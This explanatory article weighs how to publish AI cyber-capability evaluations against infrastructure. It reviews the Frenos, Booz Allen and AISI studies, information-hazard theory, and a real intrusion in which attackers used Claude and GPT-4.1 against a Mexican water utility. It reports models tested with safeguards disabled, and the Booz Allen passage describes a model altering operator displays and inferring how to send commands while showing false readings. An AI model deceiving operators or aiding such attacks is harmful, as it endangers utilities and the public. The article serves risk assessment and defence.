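# Publishing evaluations that show AI models can plan cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

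## What does a cyber capability evaluation test, and what can its report reveal?

A cyber capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can plan or carry out cyberattacks, including attacks on the computers that run power grids and water plants. Governments, AI developers, security firms and university researchers run these evaluations and normally write a report on each one. The same report can help a utility's security staff and someone planning to attack the utility.

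An attack plan is an ordered set of steps meant to reach a stated goal in a target system. If a model produces working attack plans against a simulated water plant, the evaluators can publish the whole report, publish part of it, tell only a few parties such as the model's developer and a government agency, or say nothing. The security firm Frenos chose partial publication in 2026, releasing success rates for ten models on industrial targets but, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, declining to name the models.

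The choice is hard because an accurate report can still do damage. The risk of harm from spreading true information is called an information hazard. Its size depends on uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with a model or a published finding than without it. A report that repeats what any introductory security course teaches gives almost no uplift, however alarming its title. But a single sentence naming the best of twenty models for attacking industrial targets could spare an attacker the work of trying them all.

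Uplift also depends on who the attacker is. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster and on more targets. AI developers mostly worry about novices. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, almost all of the members' danger thresholds refer to uplift, often "significant" or "material" uplift, but nobody has settled how much that is. The report adds that the thresholds generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, though these may be able to do the greatest harm.

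### Types of test

The easiest test to run is a set of knowledge questions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a second model to grade open-ended answers against a marking scheme written by experts, and checks those grades against human ones. A good score shows that the model knows the subject, but not that it can apply the knowledge. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone.

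Isolated hacking challenges, known as capture-the-flag challenges, come closer to practice. The tester hides a string of text on a vulnerable server, and the model passes if it finds the string. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that software can grade these challenges instantly, but the result is only pass or fail, so evaluators add checkpoints to see how far a failed attempt got. Ghanem also noted that solutions to public challenges circulate online, that most challenges run on a handful of Linux machines that can all connect to one another, and that hardly any include a defender watching for intruders.

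Many of these challenges have also become too easy for newer models. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues gave an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges, and it solved 11, but only one of the 12 hard ones. AISI later reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each of those tasks tests one skill, and a real intrusion needs dozens of steps in the right order.

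Planning tasks test whether a model can put the steps of an attack in the right order. The evaluator tells the model about the target, the attacker's existing access, the available actions and the goal. The model returns a plan, and a simulator checks whether its steps, taken in order, would reach the goal. A plan fails if it skips a necessary step or assumes a privilege that the attacker lacks. Frenos used this design. Key4biz's *Come l'AI aiuta a pianificare attacchi cyber a reti elettriche e idriche* stresses that it measures reasoning about a route through a system, with the facts supplied, and that the model never has to break into anything. In that respect, a planning task is less realistic than a hacking challenge.

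A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model or a person can attempt an attack without touching real systems. The model has to find out what is on the network, recover from dead ends and use what it learned in one part of the network in another. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* used two ranges, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Ranges can include firewalls, several operating systems and monitoring tools. For industrial targets, they can also emulate the controllers, so that success requires changing a physical process and not just reading a file. Good ranges are scarce, partly, according to Ghanem, because the people with the skills to build them are busy defending real networks.

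The most realistic tests use real software or real equipment. The consultancy Booz Allen built an isolated copy of a factory's systems in a Virginia laboratory, with hundreds of devices, working industrial controllers and a robotic arm. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the models had to pause for human approval before anything physical happened. In tests on real software, models look for unknown flaws in products that people already use. A weakness found in these tests may also exist in thousands of working systems, which is rarely true of one found in a simulation.

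All of these tests measure the model's own performance. To measure uplift directly, evaluators have to compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. AISI runs such studies but says they are too slow and demanding to cover every capability of concern, so for most published results, readers have to infer uplift from what the model did alone.

### Safeguards and elicitation

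Developers limit misuse of their models with safeguards such as refusals, classifiers that detect dangerous requests, monitoring, and account controls. Evaluators often switch these off because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task, and a user who gets around the refusal will have access to whatever ability the model has. For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the developer cannot enforce safeguards at all. AISI therefore asks developers for a "helpful only" version of the model alongside the version meant for release, and for the ability to turn safeguards on and off.

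The resulting score describes a version of the model that ordinary customers cannot use, so readers who take it as a measure of what any subscriber can do today will overestimate the danger. Dismissing the score for that reason, however, assumes that the safeguards work, which needs a separate test.

The other large influence on the score is elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and expert effort that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Testers may reword the instructions, train the model further on similar tasks, or build scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and feeds results back to it. Computing budget alone makes a large difference. When AISI compared seven models on its two ranges, each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use during an attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount, and AISI saw no plateau.

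A score is closer to a lower bound on a model's capability than to an upper bound. AISI says it is still a long way from being able to claim that its testers get as much out of a model as a well-motivated user might. Scores can also be too high when testers tune their methods on the tasks they later score, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Readers need to know how hard the testers tried to elicit a model's capabilities, but publishing the methods that raised the score might also help attackers get better results. AISI counts knowledge of how to elicit harmful capabilities and remove safeguards among the sensitive information that evaluators hold.

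### Operational technology

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as water treatment or electricity distribution. Installing a security update in an office usually just means restarting a computer, but in a plant, the machine that needs the update may be running a pump. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) reports that testing and updating industrial systems risks interrupting services that people depend on, and that many operators are short of staff and money. Some equipment reacts badly to unexpected network traffic, so even a failed attack could stop it.

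The equipment is also old. *Project Glasswing*, an article in the electricity trade magazine POWER, mentions grid operators running decades-old control systems. These problems predate AI. Margaret Cunningham of the security firm Darktrace says in Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) that infrastructure operators have had trouble with patching, among other problems, for years.

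Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, after AISI's latest tests, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in general to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days" and to take offline any old system that they cannot patch or monitor. An office can retire an old server, but a water utility has to keep the controller that runs its pumps until it has a replacement. Until then, it can do little more than restrict remote access, separate the controller from other networks and rehearse recovery. A published detail that helps an attacker may therefore stay useful against a water plant long after office networks have removed the same vulnerability.

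### Who evaluates, and what they want from publication

Developers test their own models to decide on safeguards and to show customers and governments that they have done so. They usually report the results in a system card, a document released with the model. OpenAI published *Path to Astra* before it released GPT-6 Astra, saying it aimed to be "transparent about what risks remain". But a developer also has trade secrets and a product to sell, so outsiders have reason to want an independent assessment.

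AISI, a government institute, says it aims to check companies' claims independently, help developers improve their safeguards and prepare government for new risks. It wants developers to know enough to trust its results and fix problems, without revealing its full testing method to them. Security firms publish to inform defenders and, presumably, to advertise their expertise with striking results. Academics have the strongest professional reason to release everything, since other researchers cannot repeat an experiment without its materials.

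### The six parts of a report

These interests conflict less often if the evaluator decides separately whether to publish, share privately or withhold each of an evaluation report's six parts.

The *headline result* is the claim about what the model achieved, usually a success rate on a type of task. For example, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports an average success rate of 100% on the firm's network attack challenges and 52% on its evasion challenges. A headline result has to include what the percentage counts. Frenos, for instance, distinguished coverage, the share of attack routes on which a model succeeded at least once, from consistency, the share of all attempts that succeeded. A model that succeeded once in ten tries on every route would score 100% on coverage and 10% on consistency.

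*Model identity* is the exact system under test, including its developer, name and version, and whether its weights are open. The name alone may not identify the system. AISI found that a newer checkpoint (a later saved state) of Mythos Preview completed a range that no model had completed before, so the name covered two systems with different abilities.

*Test conditions* are the facts a reader needs to interpret the score. They include the state of the safeguards, the attacker's starting access, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the defences in place. For AISI's Zero Energy range, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that safeguards were disabled, no human or AI team responded to incidents, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168 a run. Test conditions also include a general description of the elicitation, for example that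 testers gave the model standard tools and no human hints, but not the prompts and tools themselves.

The *test materials* are the tasks, prompts, scaffolding, simulator files and answer keys that another person would need to run the test again. A diagram of a fictional water plant with three pumps and a storage tank would be a harmless example. Evaluators have a scientific reason to withhold even harmless materials, because later models could learn them in training and score well from memory. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes a test built from multi-stage scenarios, keeps the scenarios private for this reason.

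*Run records* are logs of what the model did, including its commands, reasoning, errors and finished attack plans. An innocuous entry might record that the model abandoned one server after an hour and went back to another. Ghanem points out that defenders can learn from such logs what an AI attacker looks like on their own networks. A complete log of a successful run could also serve as instructions for an attack.

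*Discovered flaws* are previously unknown weaknesses in products that people use outside the test. POWER mentions one that Mythos Preview found in the operating system OpenBSD, where it had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Only for this part do evaluators have an established practice to follow, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Weaknesses that testers planted in a range do not count as discovered flaws, and neither do mistakes in building the range. For example, AISI found that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy had given the models a better starting position than it intended. That mistake belongs with the test conditions because it affects how readers should interpret the score and exposes no one's real network.

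An evaluator who separates the parts still has to check each one for information from the others. A log may contain details of an unreported flaw, and an exact description of the test conditions can reveal which model was tested even when the report doesn't name it.

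## What have tests shown about AI attacks on infrastructure?

The best AI models can plan attacks on simulated industrial systems with few failures. They can also carry out long attacks on simulated networks and operate real industrial equipment in a laboratory. None of the tests described below shows a model breaking into a working power or water system or causing lasting physical damage. News coverage often fails to make these distinctions, partly because a single percentage is easier to report than the conditions that produced it.

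### Attack plans: the Frenos study

Frenos published its study in October 2026. According to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, the company gave the same tasks to six frontier models (the most capable at the time), two American open-weight models and two foreign ones. Yeni Şafak breaks the study's 16,980 tests down into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs. The widely quoted success rates are for complete plans, about 15% of the total, or an average of 252 attempts per model.

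Because Frenos supplied the facts about each target, the task is a bit like planning a route through a locked building with a floor plan and a list of where the keys are. The planner has to collect each key before reaching the door it opens, but doesn't have to find the building or pick a lock. It is unclear from news accounts how the 576 simulated runs relate to the scoring of the 2,520 plans, or whether the simulator ran every plan in full.

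Three of the six frontier models succeeded in 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% of their attempts, and the other three in 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9%. The better of the two foreign open-weight models succeeded in 36.2%, a higher rate than three of the frontier models. The better of the two American open-weight models succeeded in 5.2%.

The weaker models could understand industrial systems fairly well and still trail by a gap that wide, because errors add up over a long plan. Suppose a plan needs ten correct decisions, and a mistake in one does not affect the others. A model that gets each decision right 99% of the time will produce a working plan in about 90% of attempts, while a model that is right 89% of the time will do so in about 31%. This is only an illustration, since real plans vary in length and their steps depend on one another. But it suggests that a fairly small improvement in a model, or in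 the software around it, could move it from the lower group to the upper one.

Among the failures that Frenos described, some plans skipped a step or assumed privileges that the attacker lacked. Key4biz notes that a competent person could catch such errors and correct the plan. A flawed plan may therefore be more useful to a skilled attacker than to a novice, who would have trouble telling it from a good one.

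Coverage matters more than consistency to an attacker who can easily check whether a plan works. If a model succeeds 18% of the time and its attempts are independent, ten tries at the same route have an 86% chance of producing at least one working plan, which is all that coverage requires. An attacker who can't check plans has to choose one without knowing whether it works, so consistency matters more. Frenos had a simulator for checking plans. Someone planning to attack a real water plant usually wouldn't, and trying a bad plan on the plant itself could alert the operator.

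The scores might understate what the models can do. In *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026), Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas said that the researchers had used a relatively simple setup and that a more capable one could have given the models "more of an edge". That is plausible, given how much elicitation matters in other evaluations, but Frenos did not measure it. The news accounts also don't report whether the models' safeguards were on. If they were, some low scores could reflect refusals instead of poor planning.

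The open-weight models scored far below the best commercial ones, and the simplest explanation is that they were worse at the task. Yeni Şafak reports that the gap points to weaknesses in the models' security safeguards, but the scores give little support to this, since weak safeguards should make a model refuse less often and so, if anything, score higher. As Key4biz points out, the scores also can't be used to rank countries, because they come from particular versions of a few models.

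The open-weight scores matter mainly as a guide to how soon anyone will be able to download a model that plans as well as the best-scoring ones. Sabin calls it "only a matter of time" before freely available models make such attacks easier, but Key4biz notes that the study does not establish when an open-weight model will match the best results, or that one inevitably will. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in general cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. If industrial planning follows the same pattern, operators have only months to prepare. However, AISI's estimate comes from other kinds of task, and because Frenos withheld the models' names, outsiders cannot work out how old its three best-scoring models already were.

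For the same reason, the study cannot support the claim in Sabin's title that AI is "getting better" at this. Frenos tested ten models at one time, and readers can't see a trend without knowing which models are newer. The evidence for improvement comes from repeating the same tests on successive models, as AISI has done with its cyber ranges.

### Real equipment in a laboratory: Booz Allen

Booz Allen published its study on 6 October 2026, about two weeks before the first reports on Frenos. Its copy of a factory included industrial controllers, a robotic arm, a motor and the supervisory software that operators use to monitor and control a plant. The network had separate office, intermediate and production zones, like a working factory's. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports, citing The Register, that Booz Allen used two advanced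 models from leading providers and declined to name them.

The models received much less information than in the Frenos study. Booz Allen's staff told them which ranges of network addresses they could work in and gave them general directions, but no engineering documents, source code or specialist guidance on OT. The models had to find and identify the equipment, look for weaknesses and exploit them. They reached all eight objectives the company had set.

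In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found a robotic arm, gained administrative control of it, mapped its protective zones and limits of movement, and moved it. In a test of the supervisory software, a model tried to change what operators saw on their screens. It first altered the wrong version of the display, but when nothing changed, it found and altered the version in use. The same software had open connections to 14 industrial devices, and the model identified a possible way to send commands to the controllers while showing operators false readings. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model only inferred this possibility, and that the test did not show it deceiving a real operator with false measurements.

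Help Net Security reports that the models invented little and mostly relied on the devices' own functions and on default passwords, as a skilled engineer could. A single run combined discovery, research, programming and troubleshooting that had previously taken several specialists days. If that comparison is right, the models would mainly help an attacker by replacing a team, which could matter more to a small criminal group than to a state that already employs one.

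Firewalls, separation between network zones and security software on individual machines slowed the models, blocked some actions or flagged unusual activity. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a setting that allowed control only from the machine itself prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. In other cases, the models switched methods or found another route. Alerts help only if staff act on them, and 16 minutes is a short time for a plant's staff to notice an alert, decide that it is genuine and disconnect something.

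People had to approve physical actions, and InfoCom and Eurasia Review say they also had to approve each exploit, meaning each use of a weakness to gain access or control. The test therefore did not show a model running a whole attack unattended. But a criminal using the same model could simply approve every step. The approvals would matter more if the staff had also rejected bad ideas or steered the models toward good ones. A full record of their decisions would show how much they contributed to the success.

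The models reached each of the eight objectives at least once, but this result does not measure the share of attempts that succeeded. Booz Allen chose the objectives and the environment, and InfoCom describes the findings as preliminary. Eurasia Review says that independent replication is needed to establish how broadly the findings apply. Another laboratory might, for example, use equipment that checks who is sending it commands, which many industrial devices do not do.

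Two smaller tests also used an AI model on industrial targets, with more help from people. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes one by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, on a model of a water treatment plant that combines computers with a physical process. The laboratory built software that let Claude turn plain-language instructions into chains of attack steps, some of which used tools the researchers had written in advance. The aim was to test the plant's defences realistically by recreating an adversary's behaviour. The laboratory estimated that Claude made it possible to reconstruct an attack in three hours instead of several weeks. This estimate rests on expert judgement, not on a comparison of people working with and without Claude, and part of the time saved is due to the tools.

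Cybersecurity Dive reports that researchers at the security firm Forescout, working with real industrial controllers, used Claude to adapt an attack on a known flaw in one controller so that it worked on another device. They concluded that AI could lower the barrier for attackers, but that significant hurdles remained before anyone could repeat such an attack without human guidance. The test covered one step, and the researchers already knew about the flaw. Adapting existing attacks is still a practical worry in industry, because a component with a known flaw can be used in several products and stay in service for years.

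Academic researchers have built tests specifically for electricity systems, including CritBench and GridStratLLM. Tests on Booz Allen's plant and the laboratory's water works cannot replace these, because a grid has its own equipment and ways of failing. A model that can move a robotic arm may not be able to work out how a substation behaves.

### AISI's simulated networks

AISI has tested successive models on the same ranges, so its results are better evidence of change over time. It compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step corporate range called The Last Ones and a seven-step industrial range called Cooling Tower. The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. Although Cooling Tower is much shorter, no model completed it until the spring of 2026.

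In April 2026, no model had completed Cooling Tower. In May, a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and a standard confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The fact that a model completed it at all is more informative than the 30% rate, and it shows how quickly a claim that no model can do something can become outdated.

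Both of these ranges contain weaknesses for the models to find. AISI built its next range, Zero Energy, without planting a route through it. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it contains no OT. It is relevant to infrastructure because intruders may try to reach a utility's control systems through its office network.

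AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The corporate, management and research parts of the network each had separately administered Windows accounts and computers. Protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, security software on individual machines, and a dedicated computer for the most sensitive administrative work. The models began with a connection to the network but no account on its Windows systems, and AISI told them only that their goal was to gain administrative control of the research part.

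In results AISI released in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median time and cost were 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security. AISI said the models formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

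The $168 is the cost of a successful run on a small network, with the safeguards off and the goal already chosen. It would buy very little of a human specialist's time, but it excludes choosing a target, getting a first connection to it, evading its defenders and making use of the access afterwards. "Every completed run" also excludes unfinished runs, so it is not quite the same as every attempt.

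Some of the conditions made the task easier than a real intrusion, most importantly that nobody was watching for intruders. A security team would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra, far longer than in Booz Allen's fastest run. AISI also switched off a Windows feature that isolates sensitive credentials, because it did not work well inside the simulated machines. And the router misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, a stage that AISI had meant to test.

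The simulated network was also unusually simple, with no real users, no cloud services for managing accounts and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in most organisations. Some of these differences might make a typical company easier to break into than Zero Energy, because real users click on malicious links and old systems have known flaws. The models could also have done better with more computing power, better scaffolding or a person steering them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

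Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up, and his agency advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments. He also warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. That seems fair, because Zero Energy shows that the best models can now get past careful configuration when no people are defending the system.

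### Four claims that headlines merge

A headline about AI "hacking" a power grid can mean that a model can plan an attack, carry one out in a simulation, carry one out against defended real systems, or cause lasting physical damage. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next.

The evidence that AI models can plan attacks on infrastructure is strong, at least for the best models. Frenos measured this ability directly over many attempts, but it gave the models the relevant facts. Booz Allen's test partly addresses that limitation, because its models drew up detailed plans from little more than the boundaries of a network. Nobody has shown how often a model could plan successfully against a real utility, where its information might be incomplete or wrong and no simulator would check the plan.

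There is also good evidence that models can carry out attacks in simulation. The Zero Energy results show this for a hardened office network, and the Cooling Tower results show it less reliably for a small industrial network. Booz Allen's test was more realistic because the controllers and the robotic arm were real, although the factory was not. A model that can operate real controllers in a laboratory has solved many of the technical problems it would meet in a plant, but it has not had to deal with a plant's staff, its undocumented changes or the consequences of accidentally disturbing something.

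None of these tests offers direct evidence about attacks on defended real systems, because an evaluator can't let a model attack a working water plant. The available evidence comes from real intrusions, in which people used AI as one tool among several. Axios reported in August 2026 that, according to US officials, hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that had played a key role in attacks on American water systems. In Mexico, intruders used commercial models against a water utility but, as far as investigators could tell, did not reach its control systems.

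In October, Help Net Security counted disruptions at water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over six months, along with a four-day shutdown of a gas-turbine power plant in Britain. Nobody had publicly attributed any of them to AI. This is consistent with the officials' warning, because a person who runs a script that a model wrote is still the attacker, and investigators may never learn where the script came from. The lack of attribution is therefore weak evidence that AI played no part, and no evidence that a model could have caused the disruptions unaided.

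It is also uncertain whether AI models could avoid detection. Frenos's planning tasks did not test this, and Zero Energy had no defenders. Thomas told Sabin that a model inside an industrial network could map it patiently, without needing to eat or sleep, and Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin said that AI agents can already gather information without necessarily setting off alerts. They may be right, but a test with a capable security team on duty would be better evidence of the risk to a real utility than another success on an undefended range.

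Causing lasting physical damage is harder still, because an attacker with access to a machine must also know how to break it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intrusion at an Israeli food producer in which the attacker changed settings in a refrigeration system and destroyed its compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding it. Sending a command to such a system has been easy for years, but knowing which command will ruin the equipment takes an understanding of refrigeration. The security firm Kaspersky collected roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations for the second quarter of 2026, and only a handful reached the machinery.

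Malware aimed at Israeli water plants shows the same shortage of engineering skill. The security firm Darktrace found that the program, ZionSiphon, could copy itself to USB drives, but that a coding mistake made it self-destruct before it could attack anything. Its developers evidently wanted to cause harm, but they had left the part that required knowledge of the plant, the code for interfering with water treatment, largely unwritten.

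It is still unclear whether AI models can supply that knowledge. The question matters because the need for it may have kept destructive attacks rare. Booz Allen's models found the robotic arm's limits of movement and stayed within the approved test, which shows that they had some understanding of the equipment but not that they could wreck it. To find out, evaluators would need to ask experienced plant engineers to judge, in a closed setting, whether a model's proposals would cause lasting damage or only trip a safety system.

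Attackers can hurt people without destroying equipment, though. The incidents at American water utilities caused flooding and loss of pressure, and a day without water is a serious problem for a town even if no pumps are damaged. Temporary disruption takes less engineering knowledge than destruction, so models may become useful for it sooner.

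## What could attackers learn from a published result?

An evaluation report can help an attacker even if it contains no instructions. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several types of information hazard, and three apply directly to tests of AI cyberattacks.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint for a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared person needs. Bostrom notes that merely showing something to be possible can make others more likely to succeed in copying it. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something people could already have found. Someone who wants to do harm has to search through many options for a good one. A ranking of water plants' weaknesses by how easily AI models exploited them would shorten that search, even if every weakness was already in a public manual.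 Pointing out that the information was already public therefore answers only part of the objection to publishing it.

### What each part of a report gives away

The value of each part of a published result depends on the attacker. A criminal group might be a few people with general hacking skills and no industrial engineers. A state can employ specialists and build its own cyber ranges, so it has less to learn about what AI models can do but can make better use of technical details.

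The headline result is mainly an idea hazard. A criminal group might assume that a general-purpose AI model would be no help against a power station, and never try one. If the group read about a 90% success rate, it would learn otherwise and might keep going after its first failures. Most of this harm comes from the first credible result. Frenos, Booz Allen and AISI all published in the last three months of 2026, so attackers would learn little from one more report with the same conclusion.

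A published result is more useful to attackers if it includes cost figures. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that attackers are likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, requires little expertise or helps them avoid detection. From AISI's Zero Energy results, an attacker can learn roughly how long a successful run takes and that it costs $168. The results don't show how to avoid detection, because nobody was monitoring the network.

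The name of the best model is an attention hazard, and how much it helps an attacker depends on how easily they could find that model themselves. In Frenos's study, three of the six frontier models did well and three did badly. A group that picked three at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one good one, but to find out which were good, it would need an industrial simulator or an engineer to check the plans. Attackers can easily tell when a break-in to an office computer has worked, so the name saves less effort there.

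A model's name is also more useful to attackers if its weights are open, because no developer can then close their accounts. A criminal group might therefore gain more from the name of the foreign open-weight model that succeeded in 36.2% of Frenos's attempts than from the name of the commercial model with the top score. A state could presumably test all ten models itself.

Most test conditions are harmless to publish, but a detailed elicitation method can be hazardous. Prompts and scaffolding that improve one model's plans may well improve the next model's too, so this data hazard could outlast the model in the report. A state's programmers could probably build something similar given time, but a criminal group might never manage it. For that group, the published method could turn a model that usually fails into one that usually works.

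Attackers can use test materials to practise. A criminal group with the simulator and answer key for a fictional water plant could generate plans until one worked and learn what a good plan looks like. The danger is greater if the simulator closely resembles real plants, and one that copied a particular utility's network would show attackers how that network is laid out.

Records of a model's runs usually contain the most usable detail. According to Help Net Security, AISI said the models' work on Zero Energy drew on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography. An attacker can do almost nothing with that description, but a complete log would show which steps worked and in what order. A state might study the log for new techniques, and a criminal group could ask another AI model to help adapt it.

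An unpatched flaw is the clearest data hazard, because an attacker can use it against real systems without repeating the evaluation or even using AI. A state probably has the most to gain, since it has the resources to develop a reliable attack and can keep it for a crisis. Criminals may only need the flaw to stay unpatched long enough for one round of extortion.

Withholding information can also reveal something. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, an evaluator who announces that a finding is too dangerous to release tells attackers that it is worth looking for. Frenos published the gap between its ten models but not their names, which let attackers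 know that the choice of model matters a great deal, though this may still be safer than naming them.

### When attackers gain more than defenders

Whether publication does more harm than good also depends on defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, compare what attackers and defenders could do with a finding. They ask whether attackers would discover it themselves or learn it from each other anyway, and whether they could understand and apply it. They ask the same about defenders. They also ask how many people would start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

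The attackers who benefit most are skilled enough to use the finding but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". For most published results about AI models, the best-resourced states could probably discover the finding themselves, and complete novices probably couldn't use it. Organised criminal groups and less advanced states are the most likely to be in the zone.

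Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that evaluators ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt, and reject the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Their test is a good way to set a common policy, because otherwise every evaluator could use that argument as an excuse to publish. It works less well once a finding is public. After AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra could complete Zero Energy, another laboratory with the same result would have protected nobody by withholding the model's name.

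Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosing software flaws often favours defenders, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. They contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. It let someone with an ordinary key to a building work out the master key, and the researcher knew of no simple and fully effective remedy except to stop using master keys.

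Like locks, operational technology (OT) is harder to fix than most software once a weakness is published, because patching is slow and some weaknesses have no patch. Help Net Security reports that a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has been connecting to industrial controllers with the manufacturers' own configuration software since at least March 2026. The intruders don't need to exploit a software flaw, because the exposed controllers accept the connection.

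Limited money and legal obstacles further slow security improvements. According to Axios, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried under the Biden administration to make water utilities adopt basic cybersecurity measures, but withdrew the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups. The utilities that most need a published warning may not have staff with time to read it.

AI also makes it easier for attackers to apply what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in 2020 that less capable attackers would find it harder to use a publication that came without code or practical tools. In 2026, such attackers can ask a model to write the code. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint warning from five US government agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA), describes attackers who used AI to turn public information about industrial controllers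 into attack scripts. The agencies say this dramatically reduces the expertise and time such scripts require. The Goldilocks zone now probably includes people who could not have followed a technical report a few years ago. This is perhaps the best argument for caution about OT, because it applies even to details that evaluators once had good reason to consider harmless.

The argument is much weaker against publishing a headline result. The agencies' advice starts with listing the controllers in use, patching them and making sure that nobody can reach them from the internet. A utility can do this without knowing which model did best in a test or what commands it ran. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework therefore supports publishing less technical detail about OT than about ordinary software, but gives little reason to hide that AI models can plan such attacks. The framework also deliberately leaves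 out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, so it cannot by itself settle whether to publish.

### The Monterrey intrusion

An intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, shows what attackers could already do before the main studies of AI and infrastructure appeared. It was part of a campaign against nine Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, the security firm Gambit published its first account on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April. Gambit's researchers say that a small group used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the campaign and stole data that included 195 million identities and detailed tax records.

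Gambit asked Dragos, a security firm that specialises in industrial systems, to help analyse the attack on the utility. For *AI in the Breach*, Dragos examined more than 350 of the intruders' files, most of them AI-generated malicious scripts. The intruders had broken into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the plant's industrial systems, and identified it as important although the intruders had given it no background on OT. Until then, according to Help Net Security, the intruders had been looking for data to steal. Claude studied manufacturers' documentation and tried many likely passwords on the server, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the intruders got into the OT network.

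Dragos concluded that the models had mainly made the work faster. The hacking techniques were already public, and Claude combined them into a 17,000-line program that it kept improving during the intrusion. Developing such tools traditionally took days or weeks, but here it took hours. In May 2026, Dragos wrote that current models did not provide new capabilities specific to OT, though they made OT more visible to intruders already inside an office network. Booz Allen's results five months later suggest that newer models can do more once they reach the equipment.

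The campaign began about ten months before Frenos and Booz Allen published their studies, so neither can have influenced it. Developers and AISI had published other evaluations by then, and the intruders may have read some of them. But they hardly needed to, because they chose products from two of the best-known AI companies and could discover the models' abilities by using them.

The intruders had found a promising target, but good passwords stopped them. If someone had just published a serious, unpatched flaw in that server's software, it might have let them in and helped them much more than any score.

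According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, OpenAI said the intruders had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise what they took from the compromised systems, and that it had banned the accounts involved.

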